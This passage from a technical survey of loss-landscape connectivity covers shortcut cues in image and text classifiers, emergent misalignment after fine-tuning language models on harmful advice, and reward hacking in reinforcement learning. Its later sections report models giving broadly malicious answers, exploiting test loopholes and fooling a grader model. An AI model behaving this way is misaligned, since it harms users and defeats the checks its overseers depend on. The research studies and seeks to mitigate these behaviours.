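Under this definition, a network is either invariant to a factor or not, however weakly it depends on that factor. In the x₁/x₂ model, (1, 0) is invariant to x₂, (0, 1) is invariant to x₁, and every point between them is invariant to neither. Taken literally, the definition makes (0.99, 0.01) similar to (0.01, 0.99) but dissimilar to (1, 0). In their experiments, Lubana and colleagues instead compare accuracies, which show how strongly a network depends on each factor.

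They also argue that testing one factor at a time is enough, because a network that is invariant to each of two factors must be invariant to changing both at once. Their proof assumes that the invariance holds on images in which another factor has already changed, but the definition does not guarantee this. Suppose a network takes a majority vote of three cues that always agree in training. Randomizing any one cue changes none of its answers, but randomizing two causes errors. Tests of single factors can therefore miss a cue that the network uses if other cues can make up for its loss.

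### Boxes planted in photographs

Natural shortcuts are hard to remove cleanly from a photograph, so Lubana and colleagues added artificial ones. In their main dataset, some of the CIFAR-10 training images contain a box of 3 × 3 pixels whose position depends on the class. A network can classify these images from the object or from the position of the box. Using the box is easier, and networks trained on enough such images rely on it.

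They made two more datasets in the same way. In the one based on CIFAR-100, the colour of the box gives the first digit of the class number and its position gives the second. In Dominoes, each CIFAR-10 image is next to a picture of a piece of clothing, and each kind of clothing goes with one class.

Four tests show which cue a network uses:

| Test images | Network that relies on the box | Network that ignores the box |
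|---|---|---|
| Box in the position for the class | High accuracy | Its usual accuracy |
| No box | Lower accuracy | Its usual accuracy |
| Box in a random position | Low accuracy | Its usual accuracy |
| Box kept, photograph swapped for a random one | High accuracy | About 10%, the level of guessing |

In the last test, the correct label is the one the box indicates, so a high score means the network follows the box even when the photograph shows something else.

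Lubana and colleagues trained ResNet-18 and VGG-13 classifiers with and without boxes. They then searched for paths between the two kinds of network, using the quadratic curves of Garipov and colleagues, and found curves along which the networks performed well on the data used in the search. The networks along a curve reacted differently to the counterfactual tests, so the cue they rely on changes along the path even though the loss on that data stays low.

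The straight lines between networks that use different cues had barriers, even after activation matching. Jordan and colleagues found that matching leaves a barrier even between ResNet-18s trained on the same images, because the averaged network's activations lose variance. The barriers here could partly have the same cause, which makes them weaker evidence that the difference in cues matters.

### What a missing line implies

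Based on these experiments, Lubana and colleagues conjecture that two solutions must be mechanistically dissimilar if no low-loss straight line joins them, even after allowing for the architecture's symmetries.

Dissimilar solutions can also have a low-loss line between them, so the converse of the conjecture is false. The x₁/x₂ model is a counterexample, and Lubana and colleagues point out that any two solutions of a linear system can be interpolated. Even if the conjecture is true, then, only a barrier is informative about cues, because a flat line is compatible with either the same cues or different ones.

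The conjecture cannot hold for every solution. Ainsworth and colleagues built two tiny networks by hand that compute the same function, and are therefore invariant to the same factors, but that no reordering of neurons can connect. In Zhan and colleagues' model, all the student networks agree with the teacher on every input, yet a barrier often remains between them after the best possible matching. Lubana and colleagues mainly consider solutions that stochastic gradient descent finds, which excludes the hand-built pair. The student networks are harder to exclude, because simulated training produced the kinds of solution that Zhan and colleagues analysed.

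Lubana and colleagues also give a proof for a simple case, a network with one hidden layer whose output is the average of its neurons:

f(x) = (1/N) · [ReLU(w₁·x) + … + ReLU(w_N·x)]

If every network on the line between two solutions fits the training data exactly, the output for each training example is constant along the line. Each neuron's summed input changes at a constant rate along the line, so its ReLU response is a convex function of distance along the line. A sum of convex functions can be constant only if each one is linear, so no neuron can switch on or off between the two ends. Neurons in the same position in the two networks must therefore be active for the same training examples.

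They measure a cue's complexity by the number of thresholds needed to read it, and argue that networks relying on cues of different complexity have neurons that are active for different fractions of the inputs. If so, no reordering can make the neurons correspond, and no low-loss line connects the networks.

This proof assumes that the networks use different cues and concludes that they are not linearly connected. It therefore supports a restricted form of the converse, not the conjecture itself, although Lubana and colleagues present it as a verification of the conjecture. The proof also requires every neuron to have a positive output weight. With weights of both signs, two neurons could switch on together and cancel each other's effect, leaving the output constant.

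An experiment with 512 hidden neurons bears more directly on the conjecture. The simple cue was a number that was high for one class and low for the other. The complex cue was a number whose range was divided into five bands that alternated between the two classes. Linear paths connected networks that used the same cue, but not networks that used different cues. For the complex cue, the networks had to be matched first. When both cues were available in training, the network used only the simple one.

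The theory doesn't settle what happens when two networks rely on different cues of equal complexity. Lubana and colleagues expect such pairs of networks to be rare in practice, because training should pick up all equally simple cues at once. In the x₁/x₂ model, for example, the gradient is always the same for both weights, so gradient descent from (0, 0) ends at (½, ½), which uses both inputs equally. But networks usually learn a shortcut because it is simpler than the intended rule, and in that case the theory predicts a barrier on the straight line between a network that uses the shortcut and one that uses the intended rule.

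### A gap in the proof that curves exist

The experiments found curves between networks that use different cues. Lubana and colleagues also state a general result that, with enough over-parameterization, a continuous low-loss path joins any two solutions, even if they rely on entirely different cues. Their proof derives this from Şimşek and colleagues' theorem that adding one neuron per layer connects all the solutions of a network.

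A commenter on the forum post *Visible loss landscape basins don't correspond to distinct algorithms* pointed out that this step fails because the theorem assumes there is only one minimal solution, apart from reorderings of its neurons. The theorem therefore connects only networks that compute the same function. Its extension to every solution requires unlimited data, which rules out solutions that rely on different cues.

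Lubana and colleagues write that the proof of the theorem does not depend on the data distribution. But Şimşek and colleagues themselves contrast their setting, which assumes unlimited data, with a finite dataset that Kuditipudi and colleagues constructed. On that dataset, a wide network has separate perfect solutions.

The general result still holds if "sufficient" over-parameterization means much more than one extra neuron. Nguyen's theorem, which Lubana and colleagues also cite, does not assume a unique solution. It connects all solutions if the first hidden layer has at least two neurons per training example and the other premises hold. No network in Lubana and colleagues' experiments is nearly that wide. For networks of ordinary size, the evidence that curves connect solutions that use different cues comes from experiments that found such curves.

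### Why clean data leaves a shortcut in place

Fine-tuning a network on data without a shortcut may not stop it from relying on the shortcut. Lubana and colleagues trained networks on images with boxes, then fine-tuned them for 100 epochs on CIFAR-10 images without boxes. At small and medium learning rates, the fine-tuned network stayed linearly connected to the original on images with boxes and kept relying on the box. At a large learning rate, a barrier appeared between the two networks, and the fine-tuned network stopped relying on the box.

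A barrier also appeared when every image in the original training contained a box, even if the learning rate for fine-tuning was small. Lubana and colleagues' explanation is that such a network has learned nothing about the objects themselves, so fine-tuning has no useful features to build on and must change the network substantially.

The x₁/x₂ model shows why clean data can leave a shortcut untouched. Let x₁ be 1 or −1, and start from the weights (½, ½). In the clean data x₂ is always 0, so the loss is (w₁ − 1)², which does not depend on w₂. Fine-tuning moves the weights to (1, ½). The model is now perfect on clean data, but for x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1 it outputs ½ instead of 1. If x₂ had instead been 1 or −1 at random, independently of x₁, the average loss would have been

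(w₁ − 1)² + w₂²

which is lowest at (1, 0). Data in which the shortcut is present but misleading would therefore remove it, whereas data without the shortcut gives no reason to change w₂. The separation is less clean in a real network, where the same weights help to detect both boxes and objects.

In practice, clean data may be scarce. Lubana and colleagues therefore trained ResNet-18s on 47,500 CIFAR-10 images, some with boxes, and set aside 2,500 images without boxes for fine-tuning. The table shows test accuracy when 60% of the training images had boxes. Two methods treat the last layer separately, on the assumption that the earlier layers already contain the right features.

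| Method | No box | Box | Box in random position | Photograph randomized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning, learning rate 0.01 | 75.7% | 98.4% | 23.6% | 83.4% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, learning rate 0.001 | 75.8% | 98.7% | 17.5% | 90.1% |
| Retraining the last layer only | 71.6% | 95.1% | 36.3% | 57.1% |
| Last layer first, then the whole network | 70.6% | 88.1% | 21.0% | 70.7% |
| Connectivity-based fine-tuning | 74.1% | 71.5% | 73.4% | 8.75% |
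| Training from random weights on the clean images | 47.5% | 47.4% | 47.5% | 9.7% |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the network still gives the answer indicated by the box for 83.4% of the images whose photograph is random. Tests on clean images alone would not reveal this, and ordinary fine-tuning looks like the best method on those tests.

### Forcing a barrier

Connectivity-based fine-tuning is the method that Lubana and colleagues designed to remove the shortcut. If a barrier implies different cues, then pushing a network behind a barrier should make it change its cues. The method minimizes a sum of three terms:

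total = L(θ; clean images) + barrier term + (1/K) · invariance term

where K is the number of classes. The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean images, which keeps the network accurate.

The barrier term is the average, over points t on the line from the current network θ to the original network θ_C, of

| 1 − L(network at t; images with boxes) |

This term is smallest when the loss along the line is 1, so minimizing it raises the loss there from its low starting value. Without this target, the loss could grow without limit, because cross-entropy has no upper bound. Most of the sampled points lie near the middle of the line.

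The invariance term compares the last hidden layer's responses to images with and without boxes. For each class, it computes the squared distance between the average response to images from the original training set and the average response to the clean images, then sums these distances over the classes. A network that ignores the box has similar averages for both sets.

Lubana and colleagues then left out one term at a time. The table shows accuracy with the photograph randomized, when 70% of the training images had the planted cue. A network that ignored the cue would score about 10% on CIFAR-10 and Dominoes, and about 1% on CIFAR-100.

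| Dataset | Ordinary fine-tuning | All three terms | No barrier term | No invariance term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 78.6% | 8.6% | 18.6% | 8.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 89.8% | 21.2% | 88.9% | 25.5% |
| Dominoes | 58.7% | 12.1% | 29.2% | 10.6% |

On CIFAR-100, the barrier term accounts for nearly all of the reduction in the network's dependence on the cue. On the other two datasets, the invariance term alone removes most of that dependence, so the full method's success there is only partly due to the barrier term and is only partial evidence for the conjecture.

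The barrier term does not favor the intended solution. On Dominoes without the invariance term, accuracy was 74.6% on images without clothing and 28.2% on images with the matching clothing. The network had learned to avoid the class that the clothing indicated. Avoiding that class creates a barrier just as well as ignoring the clothing does, because both differ from what the original network did.

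Connectivity-based fine-tuning uses the original training images as well as the 2,500 clean ones, so it has more information than ordinary fine-tuning, which limits the comparison. It also does not always remove the shortcut completely. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, the fine-tuned network was 66.7% accurate with the box and 38.5% accurate without it.

### Text classifiers that differ only by seed

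The networks of Lubana and colleagues use different cues because they were trained on different data. Juneja and colleagues asked whether training can reach different kinds of solution when the data stay the same. They studied copies of BERT, a pretrained language model, that differed only in the random seed used for fine-tuning. The seed determined the order of the training examples and the initial weights of the final classification layer.

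One hundred of these copies learned MNLI, a task in which the model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first. For example, "The cat was scared by the dog" follows from "The dog scared the cat". A model can often get the answer right by checking whether the sentences use the same words, without working out who scared whom.

McCoy and colleagues published a test set called HANS in 2019 to expose such shortcuts. It targets three of them:

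- Lexical overlap: the model accepts any second sentence made of words from the first. It would accept "The cat scared the dog" after "The dog scared the cat".
- Subsequence: the model accepts any unbroken string of words from the first sentence. It would accept "The dog barked" after "The owner of the dog barked".
- Constituent: the model accepts any complete grammatical unit of the first sentence. It would accept "The dog barked" after "If the dog barked, the cat ran".

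Juneja and colleagues used the HANS sentence pairs in which the second sentence does not follow from the first, so a model that relies fully on a shortcut scores zero. Without using HANS, they sorted the copies into two clusters based on the convexity gap between every pair of copies, measured on ordinary MNLI validation examples.

The clusters nonetheless predicted behaviour on HANS. The researchers repeated the experiment with 100 copies fine-tuned on QQP, where the task is to recognize questions that mean the same thing, and tested them on PAWS, which contains questions with rearranged words. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed duplicates and false ones.

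| Task | Test | Larger cluster | Smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Ordinary validation examples | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| MNLI | HANS, lexical overlap | 30.1% | 9.6% |
| QQP | Ordinary validation examples | F1 0.879 | F1 0.872 |
| QQP | PAWS | F1 0.436 | F1 0.424 |

The 12 copies in the smaller MNLI cluster behave almost like models that ignore word order. The clusters differ in accuracy by half a percentage point on ordinary examples and by 20 points on HANS. The fine-tuned image classifiers of Neyshabur and colleagues, by contrast, all shared one basin.

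Models in the larger cluster still fail on about 70% of the lexical-overlap pairs, so that cluster is not the intended solution either. They also do worse than the smaller cluster on the constituent pairs, probably because a model has to recognize grammatical units before it can misuse them. Juneja and colleagues describe the larger cluster as aware of syntax and the smaller one as unaware of it. The barrier between the clusters therefore separates two imperfect strategies, each with its own shortcut.

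The results for QQP are weaker. The clusters' difference on PAWS is tiny and, relative to the spread within the larger cluster, smaller than their difference on ordinary examples. The clusters may therefore differ in general quality as much as in strategy, and Juneja and colleagues acknowledge that PAWS may not capture what distinguishes the clusters.

In a third task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, one of the 48 copies accounted for all the large convexity gaps. It did better than the average of the others on sentences from unfamiliar sources and about the same on familiar ones. This fits the pattern, but the evidence comes from only one copy.

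### What else could separate the clusters

Another possible explanation is that the models with worse shortcuts lie in sharper minima. Juneja and colleagues measured sharpness as the largest rise in loss that an optimizer could produce with a very small change to the weights. Sharpness predicted accuracy on HANS poorly, and cluster membership predicted it much better.

Copies in different clusters are further apart in parameter space, and clusters based on distance alone predict accuracy on HANS almost as well as those based on the convexity gap. The gaps could therefore simply result from distance. But distance and convexity gap were related differently within clusters than between them, which suggests that distance is not the whole explanation. Juneja and colleagues raise the possibility that the barriers cause the distance, by keeping the runs apart as they train.

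To see whether runs move from one cluster to another, the researchers compared the QQP copies at three stages of fine-tuning. Some copies near the boundary of the smaller cluster drifted towards the larger one, while those near the centre of either cluster moved even closer to it. A developer might therefore be able to predict a run's final strategy partway through. Convexity gaps measured on the training data alone were also informative. The runs lasted only the usual three epochs, so they don't show whether copies that stayed in their cluster would leave it with much longer training.

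Neuron matching did not connect the clusters. Juneja and colleagues applied the methods of Ainsworth and colleagues within each attention head and found no better order than the existing one, as one would expect for copies of one pretrained network. A better reordering may still exist.

Along a straight line between the clusters, the loss on ordinary examples rose in the middle but the loss on HANS did not. Curved paths that kept the loss on ordinary examples nearly constant were easy to find, but along them the loss on HANS rose to a peak. The networks in the middle of a curve therefore relied on lexical overlap more than those at its ends, or at least more confidently. Juneja and colleagues infer that the low-loss region contains a great many such models, and that gradient descent finds better ones anyway.

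The loss on HANS fell considerably partway along straight lines between models in the smaller cluster, so this cluster contains models that generalize better than the ones training produced there. Accuracy did not always improve with the loss.

The clusters also depend on how the model was trained. RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained for longer and with a slightly different objective. Copies of RoBERTa did better on HANS and did not fall into clear clusters, although the barriers between them were about as large as those between copies of BERT. A barrier between two copies of RoBERTa is therefore weak evidence of which shortcut each one uses.

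The clusters almost disappeared for BERT, too, when Juneja and colleagues trained the final layer alone before fine-tuning the rest. With the other layers frozen, training the final layer is a convex problem, so every run starts fine-tuning from nearly the same weights. The final layer's random initial weights may therefore partly explain why copies end up in different clusters.

### How different can networks in one basin be?

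Copies in the same cluster still vary. In the larger MNLI cluster, accuracy on the lexical-overlap pairs averages 30% with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points, compared with 0.2 points on ordinary examples.

In *How Good is a Single Basin?*, Lion, Noci and colleagues (2024) measured this variety by how much accuracy networks gain when combined in an ensemble. They compared five independently trained image classifiers with five siblings that shared the first part of their training. The siblings were in one basin in a strong sense, since random weighted averages of all five networks' parameters worked about as well as the individual networks. The same kind of averages of the independent networks were little better than guessing. Matching their neurons first helped, but did not bring all five into one basin.

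Siblings that separated earlier made more varied mistakes but were more weakly connected. To look for more variety inside one basin, Lion and colleagues used distillation, which trains a network to imitate the outputs of another. They trained each sibling partly on the correct labels and partly to imitate a different independently trained network. The siblings stayed in one basin, or very nearly so.

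The table gives test accuracy for ResNet-20. Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

| Five networks | CIFAR-100, average member | CIFAR-100, ensemble | Tiny ImageNet, average member | Tiny ImageNet, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 73.44% | 78.15% | 55.36% | 62.85% |
| Siblings | 73.53% | 75.92% | 55.80% | 59.83% |
| Siblings with distillation | 75.33% | 77.56% | 58.69% | 62.61% |
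| Independent with distillation | 75.20% | 78.42% | 58.65% | 63.29% |

With distillation, the ensemble of siblings is almost as accurate as the ensemble of independent networks. Lion and colleagues conclude that a single basin contains much of what is found in other basins, but that this is hard to find through training without using the other basins.

The average accuracies of single members suggest a more modest conclusion. On CIFAR-100, combining the ordinary siblings adds 2.4 points to the accuracy of the average member, and combining the distilled siblings adds 2.2 points. Distillation therefore improved the individual networks without making the ensemble gain more from their differences. In reply to this kind of objection, Lion and colleagues argue that distillation's benefit for the siblings cannot be general, because distillation hardly improved the ensemble of independent networks.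 But it also improved the independent networks individually by almost two points, while the gain from combining them shrank from 4.7 points to 3.2.

When both groups use distillation, combining networks from one basin gives about 70% of the gain from combining networks from separate basins on CIFAR-100, and about 85% on Tiny ImageNet. So one basin can contain quite varied networks, though less varied than those from several basins. Distillation closed less of the gap between the ensembles for vision transformers.

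All these figures come from ordinary test images, so they don't show whether networks in one basin rely on different cues.

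## Narrow and broad misbehaviour in fine-tuned language models

Fine-tuning a language model on harmful examples from one narrow field often makes it behave badly in many others. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) describes the original case, in which GPT-4o was fine-tuned on insecure code and then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. The paper also reports the effect in reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning.

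The effect shows that one dataset can have two different solutions. A model can fit a set of bad medical advice by giving bad advice only about medicine (the narrow solution) or by giving bad answers about everything (the general solution). The two solutions differ mainly on questions the training data don't cover, much like the image classifiers that relied on either the object or a planted box.

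In that respect the general solution resembles a loophole solution, but the comparison has limits. Here the training data contain harmful answers, and both models learn to give them. The narrow solution is the intended one only if the designer wants bad medical advice and nothing else. The general solution also ignores a condition that is never tested in training, "only if the question is medical", rather than depending on a misleading cue such as grass.

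### Training the narrow solution

Ordinary fine-tuning tends to miss the narrow solution. In the research update *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Soligo and colleagues fine-tuned a chat model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. The model then gave bad answers to about 60% of medical questions and about 40% of general ones. Mixing in good advice from other fields eliminated the broad misbehaviour only when there were twelve good examples for each bad one, and at that ratio the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

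Penalizing changes in the model's behaviour on other subjects worked better. The training objective becomes

total = L(θ; bad medical advice) + λ · KL(θ, θ₀; other subjects)

Here θ₀ is the original chat model, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and the KL divergence measures how far the fine-tuned model's next-token probabilities have moved from the original ones. To get text on other subjects, the researchers had GPT-4o turn each medical example into a parallel one from a field such as finance, with a good and a bad answer. With a strong penalty, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general test questions.

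With a weaker penalty, some models only seemed to have learned a narrow solution. They also gave no misaligned answers to the general questions at first, but they did when the researchers scaled up the change that fine-tuning had made to the weights. These models had learned the general solution, but too weakly for it to affect their answers. Good behaviour on general questions is therefore not enough to identify a narrow solution.

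Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested a similar penalty on Qwen2.5-7B, but computed it on the harmful examples themselves. They also tried adding 5% good examples, chosen because misaligned models assign them a much lower probability than the original model does. A second language model judged the answers. The table gives the percentage of answers that were harmful but coherent ("misaligned") and the percentage that were incoherent. Each row comes from one training run.

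| Training data | Method | General questions: misaligned | General questions: incoherent | Same field: misaligned | Same field: incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Ordinary fine-tuning | 19.75% | 11.21% | 51.73% | 32.07% |
| Medical | KL penalty | 1.58% | 0.54% | 35.77% | 3.54% |
| Medical | Selected good examples | 1.48% | 10.62% | 52.35% | 31.74% |
| Legal | Ordinary fine-tuning | 25.29% | 22.67% | 22.73% | 31.87% |
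| Legal | KL penalty | 2.21% | 2.25% | 8.73% | 3.90% |
| Legal | Selected good examples | 0.79% | 15.02% | 21.73% | 33.90% |

This version of the penalty also suppresses much of the narrow misbehaviour, because it discourages any change on the harmful examples. The selected good examples remove nearly all the broad misbehaviour and leave the narrow kind intact. Solutions that are nearly narrow may therefore be easier to reach than the mixing experiments of Soligo and colleagues suggest. Scaling up the weight changes would help check whether these models have also learned a weak form of the general solution.

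### Why training favours the general solution

Soligo and colleagues compared narrow and general solutions in three setups. In one, they trained a single vector added to the model's internal activations, and in the other two, LoRA adapters of different sizes. All three changed only layer 24 of a 48-layer model. They then scaled each trained change up and down and measured the loss on the medical training data. The general solutions typically reached their lowest loss with a smaller change, and that loss was lower than the narrow solutions' lowest. Whether a narrow solution belongs to the solution set therefore depends on the loss threshold.

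Part of this difference follows from the training objectives. The general solution minimizes the medical loss alone, whereas the narrow one must also keep the penalty low. As a commenter on the update also noted, an extra requirement can't improve the best achievable medical loss and will usually make it worse. The comparison shows that staying narrow in this way raises the medical loss, but other narrow solutions may have a lower loss than this one.

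One of the update's authors suggested in the comments that the cost comes from having to recognize medical questions. Suppose the general model gives every bad answer in the training data a probability of 0.9. The narrow model does the same for 95% of the questions, but fails to recognize the rest as medical and gives those bad answers a probability of 0.01. The loss for an answer with probability p is −ln p, so the averages are

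general: −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.11

narrow: 0.95 × 0.11 + 0.05 × 4.61 ≈ 0.33

A few confident mistakes triple the loss, even though every training question is medical. This explanation has been proposed but not established.

The researchers also measured how well each solution tolerates noise. They replaced the trained change x with

x′ = √(1 − ε²) · x + ε · y

where y is random noise perpendicular to x. If y has the same length as x, so does x′, because the squares of the two coefficients add up to 1. The noise then changes only the direction. At ε = 0.6, for instance, x′ contains 0.8 of the original change and 0.6 of the noise. At every noise level, the loss rose more for the narrow solution than for the general one.

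This suggests that the general solution lies in a flatter part of the landscape, but size may also partly explain the result. The noise is proportional to the length of x, so at the same ε it moves a larger x further through parameter space. If the narrow solutions in this test were larger, as their best-performing versions typically were, they received more noise.

### What happens without the penalty

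After training the narrow solutions, Soligo and colleagues removed the penalty and continued training on the medical data. Both the vector and the LoRA adapters reverted to the general solution. Adding the penalty to a general solution eventually produced a narrow one.

A toy model shows why this reversion is informative. Let g be a shift towards bad answers on every subject, and n a shift that applies only to medical questions. Suppose the model responds three times as strongly to g as to n. Its tendency to give bad answers is then 3g + n on medical questions and 3g on all others. If the training target is 1, the loss is

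(3g + n − 1)²

The exact solutions form a straight line that includes the narrow solution (g, n) = (0, 1) and the general solution (⅓, 0). Gradient descent from (0, 0) changes g three times as fast as n and ends at (0.3, 0.1). At that point, the tendency is 1 on medical questions and 0.9 on all others, so training learns a mostly general solution because g has more effect. Adding a penalty of λ(3g)² makes the narrow solution the only minimum.

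But if we remove the penalty at (0, 1), the toy model stays there because its loss is already zero, whereas the language models moved away from the narrow solution. A flat valley floor with an easier general direction therefore can't fully explain the reversion. Something must also drive the movement, such as a downward slope in the training loss, training noise or a penalty on large weights.

The KL penalty itself makes a slope likely. At a minimum of the total, the two gradients cancel:

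∇L = −λ∇KL

Unless the gradient of the KL term is also zero at the narrow solution, the medical loss still decreases in some direction from there, and the KL penalty was keeping the model from moving that way.

The reversion therefore shows a route that gradient descent takes from the narrow solution to the general one. If the steps were noiseless and infinitely small, the training loss could never rise along this route, so the route would be a low-loss path. Real training takes larger, noisy steps that can jump over a thin ridge of high loss. Ruling out a ridge would require measuring the loss along the route, including between steps. Even without a ridge, the loss could rise on the straight line between the two solutions, as it does between the two ends of a horseshoe-shaped valley.

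A commenter on the update asked whether a "low-loss tunnel" joins the two solutions or high-loss barriers separate them. The update does not answer the question, but Soligo replied that plots of loss tunnels might be coming.

The adapters also confine these experiments to a small part of parameter space, so a path outside that part might avoid a barrier found within it. The choice of trainable weights can also determine which solution training finds. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that LoRA training on insecure code made Qwen2.5-32B broadly misaligned, while full fine-tuning on the same data did not.

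Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for other minima by varying the learning rate. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with LoRA, using several learning-rate schedules (29, according to a later abstract of the study), some of which repeatedly raised the rate. They found no meaningful example of a run that showed less broad misbehaviour than another at a similar or lower training loss. They acknowledge that the runs may have ended in one minimum or in several that all produce broad misbehaviour. Their criterion would also exclude the narrow solutions of Soligo and colleagues, because those have a higher training loss than the general ones.

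### Mixing two misaligned models

Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, interpolated between two general solutions, one trained on bad medical advice and the other on risky financial advice. Both were LoRA adapters for the same base model. For comparison, they mixed a misaligned adapter with a harmless one trained on an unrelated task. The table shows how much of the broad misbehaviour remained when the second adapter had a share λ of the mixture. When both adapters were misaligned, 100% is the weighted average of their separate rates of misbehaviour. When the second was harmless, 100% is the misaligned model's rate before mixing.

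| Base model | Partner | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | Misaligned | 89% | 91% | 83% | 96% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Harmless | 78% | 62% | 37% | 10% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Misaligned | 92% | 86% | 88% | 83% | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Harmless | 77% | 45% | 19% | 5% | 1% |

Broad misbehaviour therefore persists along the line between the two misaligned models. These percentages count only coherent answers, so they would not reveal a rise in incoherent ones between the models. They also don't measure the training loss. The results suggest that the two models share a region of similar behaviour but don't establish linear mode connectivity.

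Shared components may explain why the misbehaviour survives mixing. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B, one each on harmful medical, financial and sports advice. They ranked the attention heads in each copy by their involvement in the misbehaviour, and three heads were in the top five for all three copies. Replacing the outputs of the top five heads with those from the original model lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical copy and from 50.7% to 12.5% in the financial one. The judged coherence of the answers did not fall.

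At some intermediate values of λ, the mixtures with a harmless adapter look like narrow solutions. With Qwen2.5-14B and the medical adapter, 37% of the bad medical advice remained at λ = 0.4, but only 10% of the broad misbehaviour. Zhou and Rodolà warn that someone who checks such a mixture only for broad misbehaviour could miss the harmful medical advice. The mixture also contains a scaled-down copy of the general solution, like the models that Soligo and colleagues trained with a weak penalty, so it may be a weakened general solution rather than a narrow one.

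### Do harmful changes have their own directions?

If harmful behaviour had its own directions in parameter space, a developer could remove those directions from a fine-tuning update and keep the useful ones. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested this idea on five Llama and Qwen models. They compared each base model with its safety-trained version and found the directions in which the weights had changed most. They then fine-tuned the safety-trained model on mathematics problems or harmful answers, and kept only the part of the update that lay in those directions.

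This part carried more of the update's effect than an equally large part in random directions, whether the update improved mathematics or made answers more harmful. In another test, they trained on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful examples and removed the same directions from the update. This made harmful answers less common but also reduced mathematical ability. The main directions of the harmful update also overlapped more with those of the mathematics update than with those of the original safety training.

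These results are compatible with shared attention heads and with merges that keep their misbehaviour, since the same components can be involved in both harmful and useful behaviour. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) defines the relevant directions differently, using Fisher information, which measures how strongly small weight changes affect a model's output probabilities. It links emergent misalignment to the overlap between a fine-tuning update and these directions, and claims that this overlap is measurable before misbehaviour appears. The two papers examine different sets of directions, so a negative result for one set does not rule out a useful signal in the other.

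Whether two solutions use overlapping directions does not determine whether they are connected. The exact solutions of the two-weight network with output w₁w₂x form two separate branches, even though both branches use the same two weights. In the cow-and-grass model, the shape rule and the grass rule use entirely different weights, but a straight line of exact solutions joins them.

### From a strict reward to a lax one

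In reinforcement learning, a model is reward hacking when it earns a high reward without doing the intended task. Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, come closest to interpolating between a reward-hacking model and an honest one. They trained copies of the same model with different rewards to write programs for competition problems. The strict reward required a program to pass every test, while the lax rewards used only tests with small inputs. A slow brute-force program can pass the small tests but run out of time or memory on the large ones.

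The share of hard problems solved under the full set of tests stayed nearly constant along the line between a lax model and a strict one, even when the researchers extended the line by half its length beyond each end. Between the two models, the failures changed smoothly from programs that exceeded their time or memory limits to programs that gave wrong answers. The mixtures again behaved very differently despite their similar solve rates. Across all of them, including the extrapolated ones, 47.2% of the hard problems were solved by some mixtures but not by others.

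A program that passes all the tests also passes the small ones, so the lax reward on these problems can't fall below the solve rate anywhere on the line. It can still fall below its value at the lax end of the line, because programs that pass only the small tests also earn it. The flat solve rate is good evidence against a large barrier for the full task on new problems, but the experiment does not measure whether there is a barrier in either model's training loss.

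The loophole here is also mild. Zheng and colleagues reran the programs that had hit a limit, allowing them 100 times as long, and between 16% and 40% passed every test. Those programs were correct but inefficient, which is a smaller departure from the task than tampering with the tests or copying a leaked answer.

Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, studied a more serious loophole but did not interpolate between models. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics problems whose prompts contained a shortcut. Between steps 20 and 80, the main direction of the weight change turned more in the run that learned to exploit the shortcut than in a clean run. The average similarity between the two directions was about 0.8 in the clean run and roughly 0.2 lower in the other. The model began exploiting the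 shortcut within about 50 steps of ordinary training, so the turn may be a result of learning the loophole rather than its cause.

They then restricted training to directions learned from a short period of clean training. After two passes through the data, the reward measured without the loophole was still above 0.5, compared with zero for ordinary training. With the strictest restriction, the model did not reach full exploitation within 400 steps, but looser versions delayed it only until about step 200. The restriction delays exploitation, and such a delay does not require a barrier between the two kinds of solution.

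A loophole solution can also be sharper than the intended one. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) argues that reward hacking often corresponds to sharp peaks in the reward. In one experiment, the gradient grew larger as a small model learned to fool the language model that graded its answers, and penalizing large gradients prevented this. The paper's theory does not rule out flat regions where the reward is wrong. In the noise tests on emergent misalignment, by contrast, the general solution is the more robust one. Flatness alone therefore does not reliably indicate which solution a designer would want.

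## Arguments for separate basins and for one connected region

The experiments do not settle whether intended and loophole solutions lie in separate basins or in one connected region. The general arguments for each view also have gaps.

### The case for separate basins

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Networks that rely on different cues have barriers between them.
2. Two networks with a barrier between them are in separate basins.
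3. Training stays in the basin it enters.
4. Therefore, early training settles which kind of solution results.

Barriers between networks that rely on different cues are common but not universal. Lubana and colleagues found them between image classifiers, and Juneja and colleagues found them between text classifiers. But among linear models, a straight line of solutions can connect models that rely on any two cues. Zheng and colleagues also found no large drop in solve rate between programming models trained with a strict reward and those trained with a lax one.

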